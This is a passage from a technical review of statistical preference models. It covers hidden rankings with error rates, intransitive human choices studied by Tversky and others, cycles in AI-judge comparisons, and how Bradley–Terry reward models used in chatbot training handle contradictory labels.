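| 10% | 35 of 40 | 87.5% |
| 15% | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| 20% | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |

Even when one answer in five was wrong, the model found three good items for most annotators. The size of the decline is uncertain because when Crispino and colleagues repeated the setting with a 10% error rate in a second series, where they varied the number of comparisons, 39 of 40 annotators passed instead of 35. Chance alone can therefore shift the result by ten percentage points, half the difference between the first and last rows.

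In that second series, 85% of annotators passed with an average of 15 comparisons each, and all passed with 35. Adding annotators improved the estimate of the group ranking but not the estimates of the personal rankings. The share who passed was 88% with 20 annotators and 75% with 120. The lack of improvement is plausible because once the group ranking is fairly well known, another person's answers add little information about how one annotator differs from it.

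Fewer annotators passed when the lists were longer. With 15 items and about 25 comparisons per person, between 58% and 65% passed. With 25 items and about 50 comparisons per person, about 45% passed, although random picks would pass less than 1% of the time. Each person in the 25-item setting had compared only about a sixth of the 300 pairs.

Crispino and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model assigned to an annotator's true preference on pairs she had not compared. These predictions were slightly better for annotators who had compared more pairs and for those whose rankings were close to the group's. The second result is another effect of the bias towards the majority.

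These results are close to a best case, since the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the model assumes.

### What the model found in the sound study

The answers from the sound experiment, in which 37 of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves, are a more realistic test. One of the twelve sounds reproduced all the recorded features of the cellist's movement. In the other eleven, Crispino and colleagues had removed the variation in pitch or volume, flattened the movement through space or slowed the sound down. They fitted the model with three groups of listeners and got a separate ranking for each group.

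| Group | Share of listeners | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | no pitch or volume variation | flattened movement, no pitch or volume variation | flattened movement | full version |
| 2 | 33% | flattened movement | partly flattened movement | 50% slower | flattened movement, no pitch or volume variation |
| 3 | 37% | full version | no pitch variation | 30% slower | flattened movement, no pitch or volume variation |

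The full version came first in one group and last in another, so a single ranking for all listeners would have described them badly. The first group was also the least uniform, with an estimated α of 2.7, compared with 5.2 and 5.3 for the others, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. At these values, a personal ranking becomes 1.25 times less probable in the first group, and about 1.55 times less probable in the other two, for each place that a sound moves from its position in the group ranking. One listener in the first group probably had two sounds in their top four that the group as a whole ranked lower, so the model did not give every member the group ranking.

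Crispino and colleagues conclude that the first group found variation in pitch and volume distracting and cared about movement through space. The ranking fits the claim about distraction reasonably well, but the claim about movement is less convincing because the sounds ranked second and third had the most heavily flattened movement.

Nobody knows the listeners' true rankings, so the study can't show how accurate the estimates are. It also can't show which group was right. The full version contains the most information about the cellist's movement, but listeners were asked which sound evoked human movement for them, and those who ranked the full version last may have reported their experience correctly.

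Two questionnaires that the model did not use provide some indirect support for the estimated rankings. Listeners who were more aware of spatial sound were more likely to have the full version and the version without pitch variation in their top four. Those with more musical training were more likely to have two of the sounds without pitch or volume variation in their bottom four. Such patterns would be unlikely if the rankings were mostly noise, though 46 listeners is a small sample for finding them.

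A more direct test would be to hide some of each listener's answers and predict them from the rest. If a listener's error rate were 10%, even a perfect estimate of her ranking would predict only about 90% of her hidden answers correctly, because the rest would be mistakes.

### How hard the problem is in theory

MCMC is not guaranteed to find good rankings within a reasonable time. Computer scientists have proved much more about a simpler problem, in which all the answers come from one hidden ranking and the task is to find the ranking with the fewest violations.

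Finding the ranking with the fewest violations is NP-hard in the worst case when some comparisons may be missing. Alon, in *Ranking tournaments*, and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), in *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, proved that it remains NP-hard even when every pair has been compared, which had long been an open question. *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a polynomial-time method for getting within any fixed tolerance of the minimum, such as 1% more violations than necessary. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items, but it rises extremely steeply as the tolerance shrinks. This difficulty matters little for twelve sounds, because a computer can find the exact answer by working out the best order for each of the 4,096 possible subsets.

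The worst case requires a contrived arrangement of answers, which independent mistakes rarely produce. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that each answer is right with a fixed probability above one half and that each pair can be compared only once. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds the ranking with the fewest violations in polynomial time. They also show that this ranking is close to the true one. The average item is off by a number of places that does not grow with n, the number of items, and the worst-placed item is off by a multiple of log n.

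A ranking that orders D pairs differently from the true ranking can have as few violations as the true one only if at least half of the answers on those pairs are wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the probability of this is at most 4% for ten pairs and at most about one in nine million for 50. There are many more distant rankings than close ones, but the probability falls quickly enough that even one of them is unlikely to fit as well as the true ranking. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only one pair, so a single mistake can reverse them. In a long list some of these mistakes are bound to happen, so no method can recover the exact order.

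This closeness also makes the search faster. The algorithm adds items one at a time to a list that is already nearly right, then considers only rearrangements in which no item moves far. But it is unusable in practice, because its running time grows as a power of n that is about 270,000 at an error rate of 10%, as Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculated in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*. Their own algorithm takes time proportional to n log n, the same as sorting without errors, and works for error rates below 25%. It doesn't guarantee the fewest violations, but its rankings are as close to the true order as Braverman and Mossel's, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

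Braverman and Mossel get the same accuracy without comparing every pair, using a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, if the algorithm can choose each question after seeing earlier answers. It can then concentrate on items that are close together rather than pairs whose order is already clear. An algorithm that can't choose its questions this way needs more comparisons. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* covers the case of randomly sampled pairs.

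The efficient algorithm in this 2017 paper ranks n items from N random comparisons and puts at most about n³/N pairs in the wrong order, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 items and 100,000 comparisons, that is 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs, or 2%. Doubling the comparisons halves the bound.

Repeating a question helps only if each answer has its own chance of being wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the majority of nine independent answers is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, so enough repetition would recover the exact order. Geissmann and colleagues instead assume that the same question always gets the same answer.

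When people's rankings differ, each ranking has to be estimated more from that person's own answers, and there are rarely enough of them. For twelve items, the number of comparisons needed is n log₂ n, or 43, times a constant that depends on the error rate. Each listener in the sound study answered 30 questions, on pairs picked at random, so the model had to infer part of each listener's ranking from the answers of others in the same group.

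## When contradictions are not mistakes

Under the error model, every annotator has a consistent ranking, so any cycle in her answers must include at least one mistake. But an annotator can also produce a cycle by following a sensible rule, and she will then give the same contradictory answers every time.

### A sensible rule that produces a cycle

Suppose an annotator compares three chatbot responses, which she would score out of ten as follows.

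| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 4 |

A rater comparing A, B and C cares most about accuracy, then brevity, then tone, but she ignores differences of two points or less because her scores aren't that precise. C scores four points higher than A on accuracy, so she picks C. A and B are too close on accuracy, so she picks A for its brevity. B and C are too close on both accuracy and brevity, so she picks B for its tone. She has preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A without making a mistake.

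If she added up the scores instead, each response would get 21 points and she would have no preference. A rule that totals each response's scores before comparing them can't produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. Other rules compare two options one quality at a time and then add up the advantages. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) proved that with three or more qualities, such a rule avoids cycles only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. Someone who discounts small differences will therefore have a cycle somewhere, though not necessarily among the options she sees.

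### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed five gambles to provoke such cycles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. With each successive gamble, up to e, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. Tversky expected some people to go by the prize for adjacent gambles and by the chance of winning for gambles far apart. He tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight who tended to do this. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember.

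Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these five majorities, so at least 15 of the student's 20 choices on some pair would have to be mistakes. If the error rate were 20% on every pair, the probability of that many mistakes on a given pair would be less than one in five million. A single ranking could explain this student's choices only if the error rate on at least one pair was close to 50%.

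In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, and gave them applicants spaced to match their thresholds. Each student judged every pair three times. In the majority choices, 30.7% of triples formed cycles, close to the 30.2% that the threshold rule predicted and well above the 19.9% that the best-fitting transitive model predicted. Independent mistakes at a constant rate can't produce cycles in more than 25% of triples on average, although the sample is too small to rule out that rate.

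None of these students noticed that their choices were intransitive. When Tversky showed one of them the cycles, the student said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing the threshold rule explained, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Asking annotators may therefore not settle whether a cycle was a mistake.

### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a majority cycle over many sessions doesn't show that anyone ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, an adviser always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her choices on any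 given day are consistent.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore assume that every answer comes from some ranking, which may change from one answer to the next. This still limits the proportions. If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, both are true at least 80% of the time, and she then also prefers A to C. In general,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

For up to five options, a set of proportions fits the model exactly when it satisfies every inequality of this form. Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one of them, but only one student did so by more than chance could explain. The student with the cycle above chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. Under the model, that student should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or in six of 20 choices, but did so in only three (15%). Regenwetter and colleagues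 add that Tversky's significance test was flawed. Under a corrected test from 1985, only one of his majority cycles was significant.

They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles, including an updated version of Tversky's. Only two of the 54 results violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations. Because that figure is an average over randomly generated patterns, the test may be worse at detecting someone who follows a threshold rule only some of the time.

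Regenwetter and colleagues defend transitivity, but their results don't support the latent-ranking model. They assume that people make no mistakes and allow one person to have any number of rankings, whereas the latent-ranking model gives each person a single ranking and treats every departure from it as a mistake. They consider the latent-ranking model reasonable for people who answer very consistently, but not for people who choose each option about half the time, because the error rate would then have to approach 50%.

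### Asking the same questions again

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw a ranking at random for every choice. Choice proportions alone can hide cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in half of her sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the other half. She chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time, which satisfies all the inequalities, even though her preferences are cyclic in every session.

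Birnbaum later reanalysed the 18 students' choices and concluded that they were not independent of one another. Such dependence would arise if people's preferences changed systematically during the study. Regenwetter's group replied that the data passed an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's new tests had an unknown false-alarm rate. By Birnbaum's account, the group also conceded that methods based only on proportions misdiagnose some of his hypothetical examples.

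His alternative is the true-and-error model. Each person answers the full set of questions at least twice in a session. The model assumes that her true preferences, which may form a cycle, stay the same throughout the session and that her mistakes are independent. Each question can have its own error rate, which the researcher estimates from the share of people who change their answer to it, without assuming that anyone's preferences are transitive. The researcher can then check whether more people repeat a cycle than mistakes alone would produce.

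The next table gives the probability of the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" for three kinds of people.

| How the person answers | Cycle in the first round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking (A, B, C), 10% mistakes | 8.1% | 0.66% |
| For each answer, one of the adviser's three rankings at random, no mistakes | 29.6% | 8.8% |
| Cyclic true preferences, 10% mistakes | 72.9% | 53.1% |

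Among 1,000 people with consistent rankings who make mistakes in 10% of their choices, about seven would repeat a cycle by chance. If 20 did, the best estimate would be that about 2.5% of the group had cyclic true preferences. A repeated cycle is strong evidence against one fixed ranking with rare, independent mistakes. It is weaker evidence for cyclic preferences, because a person whose ranking keeps changing can also repeat a cycle. The true-and-error model excludes that explanation by assuming that true preferences are stable within a session. Birnbaum and Quan's *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the method's assumptions, and found the method robust to certain violations.

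In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) retested gambles like Tversky's because his analysis had not allowed for participants having different true orders. *Risky decision making* (2016) also describes the older evidence for systematic cycles as inconclusive. In other experiments on gambles, Birnbaum found few people whose choices fitted any threshold rule like Tversky's.

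Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger evidence with lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Suppose each of three lotteries pays one of three equally likely amounts:

- lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9;
- lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8;
- lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Option A pays more than option B in five of the nine possible combinations of their payoffs, and B pays more than C, and C more than A, equally often. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, cycles were sometimes the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations that combined transitive preferences with random variation. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with a true-and-error model, and Butler and Pogrebna think his results generally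 support their own.

Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences, at least among options that researchers designed to produce them. Tversky explicitly left open how often this happens with ordinary items.

### What the error model does with a stable cycle

Suppose the annotator with the threshold rule compares each pair of responses ten times and never changes her mind. Every ranking contradicts at least one of her three preferences, so under the error model at least ten of her 30 answers are mistakes. From her answers alone, the most likely error rate is 33%. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each have a posterior probability of about one third, and more repetitions would not make any one of them more probable than the other two.

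The simple estimates of her error rate now disagree, since counting violations gives 33% and comparing her repeated answers gives zero. All of her triples are cycles, far above the 25% limit. A researcher who sees such a conflict should suspect the model. Crispino and colleagues' data include no repeated pairs, so we can't tell from them whether a listener's cycle was a slip or a stable preference.

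Information about other people can make the result look more certain than it is. If the annotator's group has the ranking A, B, C with α = 1, the model gives a 79% probability that she prefers A to C, although she chose C ten times out of ten. Her answers also lead the model to give everyone else's answers less weight, because they raise the common estimate of the error rate. If nine other annotators each have an error rate of 5% and answer as many questions as she does, that estimate rises to about 8%.

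### When only the majority has a cycle

Condorcet's three voters were each consistent, but their majority preferences formed a cycle. The same can happen with the three chatbot responses. Suppose 300 annotators each judge the responses by only one quality. One hundred rank them by accuracy (C, B, A), another hundred by brevity (A, C, B), and the rest by tone (B, A, C). Two thirds of the annotators then prefer C to B, two thirds prefer B to A, and two thirds prefer A to C.

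As with the three voters, a model with one ranking for everybody has to count at least four ninths of the answers as mistakes, so it estimates an error rate of 44%, however many people answer. But if the researcher repeated the questions, every annotator would give the same answers, which implies an error rate of zero.

A reward model has the same limitation as a single ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

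Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for several rankings in human answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. Their model attributed 59% of the comparisons to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, and 15% to a third. A single average ranking would hide the second view. But the model assigns an ordering to each comparison separately and doesn't track individuals, so the 26% could be a minority of people or a view that many people take occasionally. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the orderings.

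### Models that allow cycles

In Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama's model, an annotator who holds several rankings uses one of them for each comparison. If she ranks by accuracy, brevity and tone equally often, she can produce the majority's cycle by herself, giving each answer in it with a probability of 67%.

A ranking agrees with at most two of the three answers in a cycle, so under any mix of rankings the probabilities of the three answers add up to at most 2. The annotator with the threshold rule always gives the same three answers, so the probabilities add up to 3, and no mix of rankings can explain this cycle.

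Other models drop rankings altogether and describe each pair directly. Let m_ij be the log-odds that item i beats item j. The only fixed requirement is that m_ji = −m_ij, a property called skew-symmetry. The Bradley–Terry model sets m_ij = s_i − s_j, which rules out cycles in the underlying probabilities. A more flexible model gives each item two numbers, x and y, and sets

m_ij = x_i y_j − y_i x_j

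If every y is 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. But if three items lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 2, with x and y as their coordinates, each has a 97% chance of beating the next, forming a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model would give each player a 50% chance of winning against any other in a balanced rock-paper-scissors tournament. If some pairings were more common than others, it would rank one player above the rest for no good reason.

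A separate parameter for every pair would fit any data, including its noise, so these models need some restriction. Spearing and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry scores and add a correction to each pair, but let the corrections take only a few distinct values. Their model predicted baseball results better than Bradley–Terry in all nine seasons they studied. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, instead limit the complexity of the whole table of log-odds, as measured by its nuclear norm. They tested the model on matches they had not used to fit it.

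| Data | Players in the training data | Accuracy, Lee and Chen's model | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | 1,958 | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The flexible model helped a lot in StarCraft, where some strategies counter others, but did slightly worse in tennis. The same trade-off probably applies to preferences, but these results can't show how often people's preferences are cyclic.

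### Training a chatbot when no response is best

If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response for a chatbot to learn. Game-theoretic training looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. Such a mix is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two chatbots compete for the annotators' preference. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The equilibrium is to give A one seventh of the time, B two sevenths and C four sevenths. Each response then wins half of its comparisons against the mix.

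With real text, the chatbot approaches this equilibrium by competing against itself. It writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a preference model that adds the usual difference in scores to a skew-symmetric term, which can represent cycles. They prove that the skew-symmetric term alone, at any fixed size, can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Including the scores solves this, because a high enough score outweighs the cyclic term. In training, they emphasise the scores early on, then gradually increase the weight of the cyclic term.

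Huang and colleagues' combined model averaged 57.6% with the small language model Gemma-2B on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses, compared with 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. These gains are small, and they don't show that the cyclic term learned human cycles. The researchers found that this term may also have captured some of the ordinary ranking. They tested cycles directly only on synthetic data they built from ratings of several qualities.

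This kind of training also treats all cycles the same, whatever their cause. If the 300 annotators above each want one particular quality, a chatbot that varies its responses at random will often give them the wrong one. Learning what each person wants would serve them better.

### Cycles in human feedback

There is little direct evidence on how often people's feedback on chatbots contains cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Many existing datasets can't provide this evidence because they don't record one person's answers on all three pairs of a triple.

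*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) states that human preferences are often intransitive and describes a method for cleaning large collections of comparisons. The method repeatedly trains a reward model, checks it against human-verified labels, and corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that conflict with those labels. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model as an approximation. This makes sense if most cycles come from careless labels, but the cleaning could remove real preferences if some come from annotators who want different things.

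### Cycles in the answers of AI judges

Researchers have measured cycles much more often in language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) used two public feedback datasets and found a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on another dataset and more intransitivity for a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Asking judges to reason step by step before comparing two responses made them more accurate but more intransitive.

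These rates depend on the method. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that a simple count treats a judge that narrowly misses transitivity the same as one that clearly violates it, and also proposes a graded measure. Better instructions may not remove the problem, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success.

Some of these cycles do look like errors. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) used two AI judges to compare 20 language models on 80 questions, each in five wordings. Sets of answers with more cycles tended to give rankings further from a reference based on the public Arena leaderboard. With GPT-5 as the judge, keeping only the sets with the fewest cycles reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical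 rankings and 1 means reversed ones. This filtering didn't help for every type of question, and it made the ranking worse for the humanities.

Random errors can't explain all contradictions. Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. If the answers came from one ranking with independent noise, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it prefers A to B or B to C. All seven models violated this condition significantly on every task, even within a single wording and order. A mixture of several rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as one ranking. But for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine questions, the mixture needed only one ranking, so multiple rankings don't explain all the violations.

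The judges also gave inconsistent answers to factual questions, where different values can't explain the inconsistency. DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, and two of the rankings that Chawla and colleagues inferred from its answers put Denver third, while the dominant one put it 41st. Denver is actually 19th. Repeating the questions can show that such errors aren't random, but identifying them as errors requires checking the census figures.

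## Fitting a reward model to the same contradictory labels

Developers train reward models on contradictory labels even though no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. The training loss handles a contradiction the same way whether it came from a slip, from a threshold rule like the one Tversky studied, or from two people who want different things.

### How the training loss treats a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each answer has the probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. Multiplying the probabilities of independent answers, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the training loss:

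loss = −Σ log σ(Δ_m)

The sum runs over all answers m. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. Each term pushes the two scores apart, and its slope is −(1 − σ(Δ)). The size of that slope is the probability that the model gives to the opposite answer, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the gap is 3. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), this loss has become the default for training reward models on pairwise data.

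Suppose the labels are A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three score gaps always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so widening one gap narrows another. The loss is convex, so it is lowest when all three gaps are zero. Each label then has a probability of ½, and the likelihood of the cycle is 1/8, or 0.125. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C would fit two of the three labels but lower the likelihood to 0.064.

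A single ranking appears to do better only because it is picked after seeing the answers. The ranking A, B, C contradicts one answer, so its likelihood is ε(1−ε)², which peaks at 4/27, or 0.148, when ε is 1/3. Two other rankings fit equally well. Averaging the likelihood over all six rankings with equal weight gives ε(1−ε)/2, which peaks at 1/8 when ε is 1/2, meaning the annotator answers at random.

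A single cycle therefore gives no reason to prefer a hidden ranking to equal scores. Under the score model, the annotator has no preference among the three responses, while under the ranking model she has strict preferences and misreported at least one. If she repeats the same cycle ten times, the ranking model fits about 2.7 times better, even after averaging over the possible rankings, but it still treats a third of her answers as mistakes.

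### Labels without contradictions

Fully compatible labels cause the opposite problem. If the answers are A over B, B over C and A over C, scores of 1, 0 and −1 give them a likelihood of 0.47, and scores of 3, 0 and −3 raise it to 0.91. Moving the scores further apart always raises the likelihood, so there is no best set of scores. The ranking model returns the order A, B, C with an estimated error rate of zero.

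Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite solution in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates it. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other at least once. When this holds, the best scores are finite and unique, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them.

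Ford's condition holds only if the answers contain contradictions. It requires a chain of wins from every item to every other item and back, and no ranking can satisfy all the answers in such a loop. The loop can come from one annotator's cycle or from two annotators who disagree about a pair. In the ranking model, a contradiction within one person's answers is evidence of a mistake, but the score model cannot determine how far apart the scores are without contradictions. Suppose 100 people compare A with B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is 3.9 if 98 choose A, 4.6 if 99 do, and infinite if all 100 do, so one careless click can determine whether the gap is finite.

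The answers in Crispino and colleagues' five-item example contain a cycle among A, B and C but still fail the condition. E never lost, so its score grows without limit, while A, B and C end up equal. D lost its only comparison, so its score can be anything far below E's.

### What regularisation and shared weights change

Developers can keep scores finite by penalizing large ones. The ridge penalty adds (λ/2)Σs² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In the five-item example, A, B, C and D then all get the same score. With λ = 0.1, E is 2.8 points above them, and the model gives a 94% probability that the annotator prefers E to D. With λ = 0.01, the gap is 4.7 points and the probability is 99%. The labels determine that E is ahead, and the size of its lead depends on λ. The ranking model's answer to the same question, 97%, also depended on an assumed error rate of 10%.

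A neural network changes the fit more than a penalty does, because it computes every score from the same weights, so labels on unrelated comparisons can contradict each other. Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two answers about cooking and the shorter of two answers about history, and the lengths differ by 100 words in each pair. If each of the four answers had its own score, both score gaps would grow without limit. But if the model scores answers only by length, the two labels pull its single weight in opposite directions, and the best weight is zero.

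A larger network can distinguish cooking from history and fit both labels, and then nothing limits the reward gaps. One remedy is to cap the weights. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with limits on the overall size of the weights and on how far apart two responses' features can be. If both limits are 1, no reward gap can exceed 1, and at the standard noise level the model can never give a preference more than a 73% probability.

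A model with more features also needs more labels. In general, the estimation error grows with d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. If only k features matter, Yao and colleagues show that the best achievable rate is k log(d/k)/n. With 4,000 features of which 40 matter, the numerator falls from 4,000 to about 184, ignoring constants. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero, comes close to that rate. It also predicted preferences better than common baselines in their tests on language-model data.

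None of this helps with a cycle among three responses to the same prompt. The three gaps add up to zero for any network, so 1/8 remains the highest possible likelihood.

### Five annotators and two winners

The two models can also rank different responses first. In the earlier example, three people have the ranking A, B, C and two have B, C, A. If each of them compares all three pairs without mistakes, A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by five to zero.

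The ranking with the fewest violations (the Kemeny ranking) is A, B, C. It contradicts four of the 15 answers, which gives an error rate of 0.27 and a log-likelihood of −8.70. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C, with a log-likelihood of −8.39. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first and predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58% of the time, although most of them prefer A.

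| Answer | Annotators who gave it | Bradley–Terry | Ranking A, B, C with ε = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 73% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 73% |

At the scores that minimise the loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each item's score is zero. This means that each item's expected number of wins under the model equals the number it actually won. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, an item with a higher score also has more expected wins, so the scores follow the order of total wins. B won seven comparisons, A six and C two, so B ranks first because winning every comparison with C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

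The same total determines the items' average positions in the five rankings, which is why the Mallows model with the Spearman distance also put B first for these five people. Choosing B is defensible because two annotators rank it first and the other three rank it second, whereas two annotators rank A last. But a developer who uses the standard loss adopts this way of combining preferences, perhaps without meaning to.

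When some pairs are compared more often than others, total wins no longer determine the order, and the choice of pairs can change which item ranks first. If only one of the five annotators compares B with C, and all five still compare the other two pairs, A moves into first place, with a 53% probability of beating B. No one's preferences have changed, but B has lost four easy wins over C. The ranking with the fewest violations is still A, B, C.

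The 15 answers are only 1.4 times as probable under the scores as under the single ranking, so the two models differ little in fit. A model with a personal ranking for each annotator fits better than both. With the group ranking A, B, C, a dispersion φ of 0.43 and no mistakes, its log-likelihood is −7.56. It has an advantage because it uses data on who gave each answer, which the other two do not.

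The scores are also much easier to compute than the ranking with the fewest violations, because gradient descent finds the best scores whenever they exist. Zermelo's original 1929 method also works. It gives each item a strength, exp(s), and repeatedly replaces it with the item's number of wins divided by the sum, over all its comparisons, of 1 / (the two items' combined strength). If all strengths start at 1, the first step gives A 1.2, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so B is already ahead.

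### What each model assumes and delivers

The next table compares the two models in their standard forms.

| | Hidden rankings with an error rate | Bradley–Terry reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers against the model's order | equally likely for every pair | rarer as the score gap grows |
| Annotators | a ranking for each person | one set of scores for everybody |
| Result | an order, with a probability for each pair | a numerical score |
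| Responses covered | a fixed list | any text |

The first difference affects the probabilities more than the order. Suppose everyone ranks three responses A, B, C and makes mistakes 10% of the time on every pair. With enough data, the Bradley–Terry model puts the responses in the right order, but it predicts 84% agreement on neighbouring pairs and 96% on A and C, when the true figure is 90% for all three pairs. Crispino and colleagues' logistic version of the error layer also makes mistakes rarer as responses get further apart in the ranking, so this feature is available in both kinds of model.

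The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require pooling annotators either. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons, all with the same logistic formula. This requires enough comparisons from every user and a record of who made them. Without that record, a developer could try to infer a mixture of several sets of scores from the pooled answers. But Fang and colleagues report a proof that the mixture can't always be recovered, because different mixtures can produce identical probabilities for every pair. With two groups, at least five items and data on every pair, it can be recovered except in special cases.

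A hierarchical Bradley–Terry model is a compromise between pooling all annotators and modelling each one separately. An anonymous referee suggested it to Crispino and colleagues as an alternative to their own model. Each annotator has her own score for each item, drawn from a normal distribution around a common score. The estimates for each annotator therefore use the other annotators' labels as well as her own, and the model gives numerical scores rather than only an order.

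Crispino and colleagues say they developed this model and found it performed poorly compared with their own when each annotator makes only a few comparisons and never repeats one. They cite unpublished work and give no figures. They think this is because sparse data often fail Ford's condition, which makes the results very sensitive to the prior.

The sound experiment illustrates why this is plausible. A listener who never contradicts herself always fails the condition if we consider only her answers, so at least nine of the 46 listeners failed it. The common scores keep such a listener's own scores finite, but the assumed spread between people then largely determines how far apart those scores are. The Mallows model also relies on the group when a person gives few answers, but it estimates only an order, so it has no distances that can grow without limit.

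The last row of the table is the hardest to change. Sørensen and colleagues point out that the Bayesian Mallows model can predict how a person would rank items she has not seen. It also has fewer parameters than a model with a score for each item. But those items must already be on the list, and the prediction is no better than a guess unless other people have compared them.

### Why policy training needs scores for new responses

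During reinforcement learning, the language model generates new responses, almost none of which the annotators compared. A ranking of the responses they did compare therefore can't guide the training. A reward model can score the new responses, but its scores may be inaccurate, especially for responses unlike any in its training data.

The size of the scores matters too, because training maximises the average reward minus β times the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference model. Liu and colleagues give the solution:

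π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

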